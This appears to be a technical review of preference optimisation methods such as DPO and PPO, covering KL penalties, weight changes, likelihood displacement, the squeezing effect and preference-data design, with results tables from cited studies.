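Suppose an SFT model answers a medical question directly 1% of the time and evades it the other 99%, and direct answers earn one more point of reward. The odds of a direct answer start at 1 to 99. With β = 0.5, ideal training multiplies them by e², or about 7.4, which raises the probability to about 7%. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the probability rises above 99%. The table gives the ideal result for other starting points, always with an advantage of one point:

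| β | Factor on the odds | Starting from 1% | From 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 45% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 94% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Going from 1% to 99.6% means a KL divergence of about 4.6. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46 points, well below the extra reward of almost a full point. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 2.3 points, which exceeds the extra reward, so the ideal model stays much closer to its starting point.

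A large enough reward advantage can therefore outweigh the penalty. If a model used to give an answer once in a million times, making it always give that answer incurs a penalty of β · log(1,000,000), or about 1.4 points of reward at β = 0.1. The formula describes where training should end, but PPO may not get there, because it learns only from answers the model samples and may never sample a one-in-a-million answer.

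If two kinds of answer earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same however small β is. A reward that doesn't depend on political stance should therefore leave stances unchanged, unless stance is correlated with something that raises the reward, such as length. This would explain much of why ordinary preference pairs have only a weak effect on expressed values, without relying on the penalty.

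### How large is the reward difference in DPO?

DPO has no separate reward model, so the preference labels determine the reward difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if annotators prefer direct answers 73% of the time, the reward difference is one point. Even a weak preference can have a large effect when β is small. If annotators preferred the direct answer only 60% of the time, ideal training at β = 0.1 would still raise its probability from 1% to 37%.

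If annotators always chose the same response in a pair, no finite margin between the two responses would fit the labels. The DPO loss would keep falling as the margin grew, and the penalty would not stop the model from moving further from its starting point at any β. IPO addresses this weakness by using a fixed margin. In practice, training stops because the learning rate falls and the data run out, so a DPO model may have stayed near its starting point simply because its training was too short or its updates too small.

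Values of β are also hard to compare between losses. Standard DPO sums the log-ratio over tokens, usually with a β of 0.1. OLMo 2 1B was trained with a version that averages the log-ratio instead, with a β of 5. For a 200-token answer, a β of 5 on the average is equivalent to 0.025 on the sum, which holds the model less tightly than 0.1 does.

### A reversed description of β

Bhatia and colleagues say that a large β in PPO keeps the model near the reference and so limits changes in its values, but that a *smaller* β does this in DPO. The derivation supports only their description of PPO, which also applies to DPO because the two methods have the same objective and β has the same role in both.

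Their test for DPO varied β for one Llama model and tracked its supportive answers on three topics. This measures how far the model moves in a run of fixed length. β also multiplies DPO's gradient, so a small β could in principle reduce the change in values by slowing training, although the widely used Adam optimiser largely cancels such scaling. They give a different cause, which is that the model adheres more closely to the reference.

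The formula also suggests a simpler explanation for their claim that DPO only partly instils stances the SFT model rarely takes: the same proportional change in odds produces a smaller rise in probability when the starting probability is low. At β = 0.5, the rise in the table is 35 points from 10% but only 6 points from 1%. They instead attribute the effect to DPO's gradient, which they say is strongest when the preferred answer is already probable. But DPO weights each pair by how its margin has changed since training began, so every pair starts with the same weight.

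The penalty is less likely to explain why PPO failed to move stances in the same study. PPO's β was 0.05, so a half-point reward advantage for the favoured stance would have multiplied its odds by about 22,000 at the optimum. Training therefore stopped far short of the optimum, unless the reward model barely distinguished the favoured stance from the neutral answers the model usually gave. That is possible because the reward model had learned from supportive and opposing answers and may have scored neutral ones unpredictably. But PPO's small learning rate and the rarity of opposing answers explain the failure at least as well.

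### How far do the weights move?

Some evidence suggests that preference training keeps a model close to its starting point. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared the weights of released models before and after each training stage. It treated all the weights as one long vector and measured the size of a change as its length divided by the length of the original vector.

| Stage | Size of weight change | Leverage |
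|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining (Olmo 3) | 0.37–0.38 | 0.8–0.95 |
| SFT (Olmo 3) | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 |
| DPO (Olmo 3, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Zephyr) | 0.0004–0.0014 | 378–22,570 |
| RLVR after DPO (Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2) | 0.0005–0.0011 | 410–665 |

DPO moved the weights at least a hundred times less than SFT, but the leverage values in the last column show why this doesn't necessarily mean a small change in behaviour. Leverage compares the effect of a stage's weight change with that of a random change of the same size from the same checkpoint. Shiromani calculated how much a small step in each direction would alter the model's next-token probabilities on a fixed set of web, chat, maths and code text. A leverage of 1,000 means that the trained direction affects these probabilities 1,000 times as much as a random one, as measured by KL divergence. A small weight change can therefore affect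 the outputs more than a much larger change in a direction with less leverage.

The total change in outputs depends on how far the weights moved as well as on leverage, because KL divergence grows with the square of that distance. For Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, SFT moved the weights 183 times as far as DPO, a ratio of about 34,000 when squared. DPO's leverage was about 1,080 times SFT's. Dividing the squared distance ratio by the leverage ratio suggests that SFT changed the outputs about 31 times as much as DPO. This figure is only illustrative, because the approximation works for small changes and SFT's was large, and because the random baseline differs between the two starting checkpoints.

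A small change in weights can also produce a large change in benchmark scores. DPO changed the weights of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B by less than a thousandth of their norm, yet the model's AlpacaEval score nearly doubled.

### Why do the weights move so little?

The learning rate appears to matter more than the objective. Shiromani trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 600 steps on UltraFeedback, using SFT or DPO at three learning rates. The table gives the size of the weight change at the end of each run:

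| Learning rate | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0060 | 0.0029 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.037 | 0.030 |

Raising DPO's learning rate a hundredfold moved the weights about a hundred times as far. Despite its penalty, DPO at the highest rate moved them almost as far as SFT did. In released models, SFT probably moved the weights so much further than DPO mainly because developers used larger updates and more data for SFT.

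The last stage of Olmo 3 Think 7B's training was reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. It changed the weights by only 0.0008, about twice as much as DPO had, so a model can evidently stay close to its starting weights without a penalty.

DPO's leverage also varies with how far the weights move and with the training recipe. In the controlled runs, leverage usually fell as the weights moved further, for both SFT and DPO. When the two had moved the small Qwen model by the same distance, about 0.001, DPO's leverage was only two to four times SFT's. Much of the contrast between released stages therefore comes from how far each one moved. On OLMo 2 1B, a plain version of DPO had five to six times less leverage than the released one, a gap Shiromani traced mainly to the combination of the length-averaged loss and a large batch size.

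Weights that look unchanged in released models are also weak evidence that DPO edits only a small part of a network. Between 67% and 79% of the weights in the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models appear unchanged by DPO, but developers store these models in a 16-bit format that rounds away small changes. When Shiromani repeated OLMo 2 1B's DPO stage at higher precision and then rounded the result, about 48% of its weights matched the starting checkpoint, the same share as in the released model.

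### Has SFT already done most of the work?

The rival account starts from the superficial alignment hypothesis, introduced in *LIMA* (2023), that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough. *LIMA* used 1,000 varied prompts with answers in a consistent style for SFT, without any preference training. According to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), people judged the resulting model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

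If 1,000 examples can teach a model the right format, later preference training may add little. But GPT-4's answers were still strictly better than the fine-tuned model's 57% of the time. GPT-4 was a stronger model and had also been through preference training, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to its lead.

Prompting provides more evidence for the hypothesis. Lin and colleagues developed URIAL, a prompt containing an explanation of the task and a few example answers. It can make a pretrained model follow instructions without changing any weights, so the model must already have the ability to act as an assistant in some form.

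In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argued that such evidence relied too much on chat. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data for maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose roughly as a power law in the number of examples. Style and formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall.

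They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and one on 1,000 examples from the task:

| | LIMA examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on grade-school maths | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Share of maths comparisons won | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Accuracy on several-step questions | 21% | 36% |
| Share of several-step comparisons won | 20% | 57% |

GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the maths answers from the model that was usually wrong. LIMA's main result came from judges comparing answers, so it could have missed large differences in ability.

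Another of their experiments is easier to reconcile with the hypothesis. They asked Llama 3 8B about 100 news events from after its stated knowledge cutoff. Training it to answer multi-step questions raised its accuracy on simple questions about these events from 8% to 32%, although the training data contained no newer information. Some of this gain may be better guessing, but the rest must have come from knowledge the model already had but could not use well.

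The study shows that a model can seem fully trained in chat even when more training would still improve it. It tested only SFT, so it does not show that preference optimisation can supply what a small SFT dataset leaves out.

### A small amount of information can have a large effect

Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counted a change as superficial if adjusting only the model's final layer could produce it. Such changes were enough for safety and avoiding toxic language, but fell short on maths and TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA is also where DPO produced its clearest gain outside chat, which fits the idea that this kind of improvement takes more than a new style. However, the comparison used fully trained aligned models, so it does not separate the effects of SFT from those of preference optimisation.

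Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed a different test in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They asked how short a program with access to a pretrained model can be and still reach a given score on a task. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a set of extra weights. Prompts such as URIAL gave the shortest programs but only modest gains. Fine-tuning on a few examples did better, and the longest programs, which contained extra weights, did best.

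A 545-byte program (4,358 bits) brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, while none of the pretrained models had scored above 30% unaided. A 151-kilobyte program reached 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved on that. This helps explain why both sides found supporting evidence. A tiny amount of information can give access to much of a model's ability, but the last few points may require far more.

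Later training can be "superficial" and still have a large effect. The labels on the 200,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think contain at most one bit each, or 25 kilobytes in total, although the answers contain more. In the experiment above, far less information than 25 kilobytes was enough to more than double a maths score. Even if preference optimisation only brings out abilities from pretraining, it could still greatly improve the answers users receive.

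Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. With the best program they found for each checkpoint, SmolLM3 3B scored 58.4% on GSM8K before post-training and 82.8% after. Post-trained models needed only very short programs to reach their best scores, whereas pretrained ones needed programs of up to several gigabytes. The post-training data included GSM8K training examples, which may explain some of these differences. The comparison also treats post-training as a single step, so it doesn't show how much SFT contributed.

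### What each account predicts

| Account | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The KL penalty holds the model back | Gains grow as β falls | A weaker penalty let PPO change stances more | With the same β, DPO moved stances a little or a lot depending on the pairs |
| Updates are too small or too few | Gains grow with the learning rate or longer training | Weight changes depend strongly on the learning rate | More training often lowered chat scores |
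| SFT leaves little to add | Better SFT data shrink the gain at any β | DPO added little after SFT on GPT-4's answers | Tülu 3 still gained about 20 points on chat |

The closed-form solution suggests a way to tell the first account from the third, by checking how often the SFT model already gives the preferred kind of answer. If it does so 95% of the time, no setting of β can add more than 5 points. At 1%, the model could gain up to 99 points, and β could determine how much of that it achieves.

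SFT can leave DPO little to add. After SFT on Karouzos and colleagues' synthetic news summaries, the model's summaries beat the human-written references for 95.7% of Reddit posts, and DPO raised this only to 95.8%.

In Janiak and colleagues' safety results, by contrast, the penalty did not prevent a very large change. On one unfamiliar set of harmful prompts, DPO raised the share of safe answers from 8.6% to 97.4%, which multiplied the odds of a safe answer by about 400.

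Neither account explains why DPO slightly lowered Olmo 3 Think 7B's IFEval score. Reinforcement learning later raised the score by 12 points, so the model still had plenty to learn after SFT. A strong penalty could have made a gain smaller, but it should not have caused a loss. At the optimum, the average reward is never lower than the SFT model's, so if the preference pairs had consistently favoured answers that followed precise instructions, the score should have stayed level or risen. More likely, the pairs favoured something else, or training on them had unintended effects on the model's answers.

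## Does fitting the preference pairs improve the answers?

Fitting the preference pairs does not reliably improve the answers, because the DPO loss compares two answers already in the dataset, while users read the answers the model writes. Training can greatly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without improving what the model writes, and occasionally makes it much worse.

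Suppose that during training with β = 0.1, the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 5 and that of the rejected answer falls by 20. The scaled margin is 0.1 × (20 − 5) = 1.5, so the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.20, even though the chosen answer is now about 150 times less likely than before training. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen by 7.5 and the rejected answer's had fallen by 7.5.

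Because probabilities sum to one, the probability that the chosen and rejected answers lost has gone to other answers, and the training loss does not depend on which ones. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the loss is lowest when the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, regardless of the chosen answer's probability.

It is not necessarily a problem if training makes the chosen answer less likely. Most prompts have many good answers, so users lose nothing if the probability moves to another good one. The chosen answers may also not be worth imitating. For Olmo 3, further SFT on them made the model worse, although DPO on the pairs improved it.

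### Why might the rejected answer fall faster?

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, looked for an explanation in the gradients. They wrote the loss for one pair as

−log( x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β) )

where x₁ is the chosen answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and x₂ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The gradient for x₁ is x₂/x₁ times as large as the gradient for x₂. If training has doubled the chosen answer's probability and halved the rejected answer's, this factor is 0.5/2, or a quarter. A small fall in x₂ then reduces the loss four times as much as an equal rise in x₁. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad answers more readily than to produce good ones. They also argue that the result depends on where SFT left the two probabilities, but they ran no experiments.

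Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) derived a similar result in *3D-Properties* and tested it on a small toy network that picked from 10 answers to each of four prompts. Two of the answers never appeared in the preference pairs. The chosen answers became more likely at first, but later became less likely along with the rejected ones, while the probability of the two unseen answers rose. The network was trained on the same pairs up to 2,000 times, whereas DPO usually makes only one or a few passes through its data.

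This gradient argument explains less than it seems to, because it compares equal changes in probability, whereas the DPO loss depends on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Raising the preferred answer's log-probability reduces the loss as much as lowering the rejected answer's by the same amount. Yan and colleagues accept in their appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are of similar size. They also say that reward models avoid the imbalance, but they measure a reward model's gradients with respect to rewards. Rewards correspond to log-probabilities in DPO, and DPO's gradients with respect to log-probabilities are also balanced.

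The fall in the chosen answer's probability therefore needs another explanation. Yan and colleagues suggest that the chosen answer shares many tokens and patterns with the rejected one, so making the rejected answer less likely can also make the chosen answer less likely. The way language models turn scores into probabilities may also contribute.

### The squeezing effect

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied what happens when training pushes one token down. In the simplest case, that token's score falls and every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability. Here is one large training step against token C:

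| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | +0.90 | 95.6% |
| B | 9% | +0.09 | 4.3% |
| C | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

The step targeted only C, but B lost more than half of its probability. A gained more than five percentage points, although C had only one to lose. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It tends to be stronger when the token being pushed down is already unlikely and the model strongly favours one alternative.

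Rejected answers written by people or other models often already have a low probability under the model being trained. Lowering it further may mainly raise the probability of whatever output was already most likely, even if that output is neither the chosen answer nor a good one.

DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen answer, which complicates this. If B were the chosen token at the same point in the text, the two pushes on A would cancel, and B would become more likely. But after the first token that differs, the two answers give the model different text to continue, so the pushes no longer fully cancel. Ren and Sutherland's proof doesn't cover this case, so their experiments matter more.

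One study trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer. During DPO, nearly all of these answers became less likely, including rewordings of the chosen answer. But the models assigned much more probability to their most likely next token at each point in the chosen text. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. By comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers from −130 to −90.

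This is good evidence that probability moved towards what the models already favoured, though eight passes is more than most developers use. *SPS* (2026) describes a similar narrowing in reinforcement learning with GRPO, so the effect isn't limited to DPO. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to excessive updates from rejected answers that are already easy to tell apart from the preferred ones. If that is right, the problem is the size of DPO's updates rather than preference optimisation in general.

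### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean that the chosen answers become less probable while the loss improves. They call the displacement benign if the answers that become more probable are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Even the simplest possible training can cause it. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the average of the largest falls during training:

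| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Included "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Included "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Included "yes" and "Yeah" |

The first case is harmless, since a user would not care whether "yes" is capitalised. In the others, a model trained to prefer one answer over a similar one became more likely to give the opposite answer.

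Training a model to favour "No" over "Never" can lower the scores of both and raise the score of "Yes". Suppose the model represents "Never" by the number −3, "No" by −2 and "Yes" by +2. The model's internal state is also a number, and each token's score is its own number multiplied by the state. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the state in the direction of the difference between their numbers, which is −2 − (−3) = +1. If the state rises by 1, the score of "Never" falls by 3, that of "No" falls by 2, and that of "Yes" rises by 2. "No" has still gained on "Never", as the loss requires.

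Real models represent tokens with thousands of numbers, and training changes those numbers too. But the same thing can happen whenever the difference between two similar answers points towards a third answer with a different meaning.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. They add up the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of each answer, giving H₊ for the chosen answer and H₋ for the rejected one. The score is

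H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

and is higher when the model represents the two answers similarly. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more its chosen answers fell in probability, while in groups with low scores they rose. Counting how much of the text differed did not predict this, so two answers can look quite different to a reader and still cause displacement.

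### A model that learned to refuse less

The same study shows that displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B and had each model write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set. They labelled refusals as better than other answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so they used a reward model to choose the preferred one.

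DPO made both models refuse less often, even though the researchers were using it only to teach refusal. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another had moved probability from refusals to harmful answers.

Displacement might also have contributed to the lower safety scores of the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models after DPO, but the scores alone can't show this. The models were trained on a broad mixture of requests and may simply have become more willing to help.

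Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign in general training, since DPO has improved many chat models. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that displacement does more harm in maths, where few answers are correct and probability is more likely to move to a wrong one. Harm isn't inevitable even in maths, since DPO raised Tülu 3 8B's score on MATH by 10.5 points.

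### How often does the model rank the pairs correctly?

DPO trains a model to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the trained model then finds the chosen answer more likely. It used ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected answer. The accuracy usually reported for DPO only measures how often the chosen answer has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began.

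Most preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one of these datasets, AlpacaFarm, four well-known models scored as follows:

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Accuracy with probabilities adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% |
| Tülu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 53% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% |

The unadjusted scores are worse than guessing, at least partly because chosen answers tend to be longer. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, however good the answer is.

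Chen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy that perfect training on each dataset would produce. For Zephyr on AlpacaFarm, this was typically 98% or more. Comparing Zephyr's actual accuracy with this figure is a little unfair, because the figure is for a model trained on AlpacaFarm's preferences and Zephyr was trained on a different dataset. A low score may therefore partly reflect the difference between datasets rather than a failure to learn.

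Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked how the models ranked pairs from the training data. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because DPO widened the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

### Why are the reference model's mistakes hard to reverse?

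DPO measures progress from the reference model, so a pair can have a low loss even if its ranking is still wrong. Suppose the rejected answer's log-probability starts c higher than the chosen answer's. Chen and colleagues prove that the model ranks the pair correctly only once its loss is at or below −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and answers of 200 tokens, this gives:

| Rejected answer's initial lead (c) | Equivalent lead per token | Loss needed to correct the ranking |
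|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.47 |
| 20 | 10.5% | 0.13 |
| 50 | 28% | 0.007 |

In the example at the start of this section, the chosen answer gained 15 on the rejected one and the loss fell to 0.20. If the rejected answer had started 20 ahead, it would still be 5 ahead. A lead of 20 requires each token to be only about a tenth more probable on average.

Even ideal training would leave some of these rankings unchanged. If 60% of people prefer the chosen answer, the optimum at β = 0.1 raises its log-probability relative to the rejected answer's by only about 4. If 90% prefer it, the increase is about 22, enough to overcome a lead of 20 for the rejected answer. In practice, training usually stops well before reaching this optimum.

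Low ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model writes bad answers. The model may be extremely unlikely to write either answer in a pair, so their order may have little effect on users. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that it rose with the win rate early in training, but the win rate later fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. He and colleagues found much the same for accuracy on held-out pairs.

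### Adding SFT to the loss

The simplest repair is to keep training the model to imitate the chosen answer during DPO:

loss = DPO loss − γ · log π(A | x)

Here A is the chosen answer and γ sets the weight of the SFT term. DPO's gradient for raising the chosen answer's log-probability shrinks as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, it starts at 0.05 and drops to about 0.018 once the scaled margin reaches 1.5. The SFT term's gradient stays at γ, so it can keep the chosen answer's probability from falling.

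In the refusal experiment, adding the SFT term improved the probabilities and also stopped refusal rates from dropping. But Razin and colleagues got a larger increase in refusals by training with ordinary DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores.

The term doesn't prevent all damage. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that the term largely stopped the chosen answers from becoming less likely, but the model still lost capability on some tasks. Imitation may also generalise poorly, which may have happened with ORPO's SFT term in the safety tests by Janiak and colleagues.

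Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, used SFT more selectively. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to pairs whose answers have clearly different quality ratings, then uses SFT on the chosen answers from the closest pairs. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.82 |
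| SFT, then DPO | 9.4 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| SFT, then MixDPO | 14.4 | 16.6 | 6.17 |

MixDPO nearly doubled the gain on AlpacaEval 2 but lost part of the gain on Arena-Hard. With Mistral 7B, it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench and about matched it on Arena-Hard. The result is also sensitive to how many pairs are used for SFT. With about half of the data used for SFT, Llama's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 3.8, almost the same as before preference training.

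Part of MixDPO's benefit comes from training on the clearest pairs first, so preventing displacement can't explain all of the improvement. Still, MixDPO is one of the few fixes for displacement that substantially improve scores on a chat benchmark.

### Changing the penalty

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty. In principle, the penalty covers every possible answer, but DPO trains only on the answers in the dataset. They prove that minimising the same loss also solves a problem in which the penalty covers only those answers. If some other answer has at least as high a reward, the best solution to that problem gives each answer in the pair at most 37% of its original probability.

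SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, uses a penalty that is smallest when an answer's probability hasn't changed. In effect, β increases for an answer as its probability falls. The chosen answers still became less likely, but by less than with DPO.

They tested it by training Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's:

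| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from overtraining but didn't produce a larger gain than DPO. After one pass, the two methods scored about the same on AlpacaEval 2 (29.2 for SquaredPO and 29.6 for DPO) and MT-Bench (7.92 and 7.93). The experiments used settings chosen for DPO, so tuning might help SquaredPO. With these settings, a developer could have done about as well by stopping DPO after one pass.

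Yan and colleagues gave the rejected answer a smaller β than the chosen one, which weakens the downward push. On 2,000 maths problems, a 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model scored 38.0% with this change, compared with 37.5% with DPO, 37.7% with IPO and 38.7% with SLiC, another variant. Each score is uncertain by about 1 point, so these differences are too small to show that any of the changes helped.

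Some repairs may also address a less serious problem than displacement. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of image-and-text models, the chosen answer's implied reward under ordinary DPO rose early, then fell to about +2. A positive reward means that the answer was still more likely than under the reference model. The paper's proposed method, also called ACPO, kept that reward higher and slightly widened its margin over the rejected answer.

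These results agree with Li's comparison of 20 methods, in which no variant significantly beat DPO. Changing the loss can make it safer to train for longer, but it has rarely improved results much when training was already stopped at the right time.

### Making the rejected answers more likely first

Ren and Sutherland's fix changes the SFT stage instead. Since squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is unlikely, they trained the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers before running DPO. As a result, other answers lost probability more slowly, and the model's confidence in its most likely tokens grew less.

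Two language models then compared its answers with those from the usual method:

| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Training the model to imitate the rejected answers did slight harm at first, but the model did better once DPO had made those answers less likely again. This suggests that reducing the squeeze can improve answers. However, the models were small, and both methods were given the same number of passes. Claude rated the two methods about equally after two passes, so some of the later advantage may come from the usual method getting worse with overtraining.

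### Training on the model's own answers

A model's own answers are more likely under that model than answers from elsewhere, so using them as the rejected answers should cause less squeezing. They also give more information about what the model writes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, in a simplified setting, DPO gets no signal about an answer that never appears in the pairs.

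Yan and colleagues tested this with maths answers from different sources. They used 13- and 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 models, with GPT-4 as the judge. The changes below are in the average log-probability per token of the chosen answers:

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Change for 13B | Correct, 13B | Change for 33B | Correct, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | None | – | 12.2% | – | 36.5% |
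| Baichuan2 33B | Baichuan2 33B | −0.050 | 14.4% | −0.003 | 37.5% |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2 33B | +0.051 | 9.2% | +0.158 | 36.6% |
| Baichuan2 33B | Qwen 7B | +0.068 | 12.8% | +0.002 | 37.3% |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen 7B | +0.085 | 9.3% | +0.057 | 38.1% |

The 13B model got its best result from training on pairs in which both answers came from Baichuan2, although only these pairs made the chosen answers less likely. When both answers came from other sources, the probability of the chosen answers rose most but the 13B model's accuracy fell by about 3 points, so picking a run by that probability would have selected one of the worst.

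The 13B results don't clearly support using a model's own answers, because those answers came from the larger 33B model, and the 13B model may have gained partly by learning from a stronger model. For the 33B model, the differences on this test were small. On a second maths test, though, pairs from Baichuan2 gave the best result at both sizes, raising the 13B model's score from 58.8% to 64.6% and the 33B model's from 84.4% to 86.6%.

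Using the model's own answers doesn't guarantee safety either. In the refusal experiment, Gemma and Llama wrote all the answers in their own pairs, and DPO still made them much less likely to refuse.

Training on fresh answers from the model improves chat benchmark results much more clearly than changing the loss does, as Lanchantin and colleagues found when they compared online with offline DPO. Less squeezing and the separate reward model may each explain some of that benefit. Measuring displacement and win rates in both online and offline runs would help show how much squeezing matters.

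## Does a stronger contrast within the pairs produce larger gains?

A stronger contrast between the chosen and rejected answers produces larger gains up to a point, after which strengthening it adds little. Ordinary pairs change a model's values only a little because both answers usually take the same position. Much the same seems to hold for skills, as a model learns little from DPO when the two answers are about equally good. The data may therefore limit the gain more than the objective does. A strong contrast can also teach a model unintended habits.

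### Learning from two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between the two answers (the delta) even when both are poor. A model that already writes better answers than either one could still improve by learning what makes the chosen answer better than the rejected one.

Their simplest test counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used 5.9 per answer on average, and they trained it on answers that had only two or three:

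| Training | Bold headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |

SFT moved the model towards three headings. The pairs used for DPO favoured more headings but set no limit, so the model went far beyond any example and turned almost every word into a heading.

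The effect on general quality was much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter version. The larger model's average score over eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7.

### Matching Tülu 3's preference data

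In the main experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data for Tülu 3 8B but kept the prompts and the SFT checkpoint. The original data contained answers from strong models, including some with 70 billion parameters or more, which GPT-4o scored at a cost of about $10,000. For the new data, they took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from an even smaller one in the same family, without using a judge.

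| Preference pairs | Average of 11 tests | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | MATH | Safety (separate tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 | 12.2 | 46.8 | 31.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 | 52.1 | 39.9 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 | 54.2 | 40.9 | 89.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 | 57.7 | 42.6 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | 63.0 | 32.8 | 56.1 | 42.6 | 87.3 |

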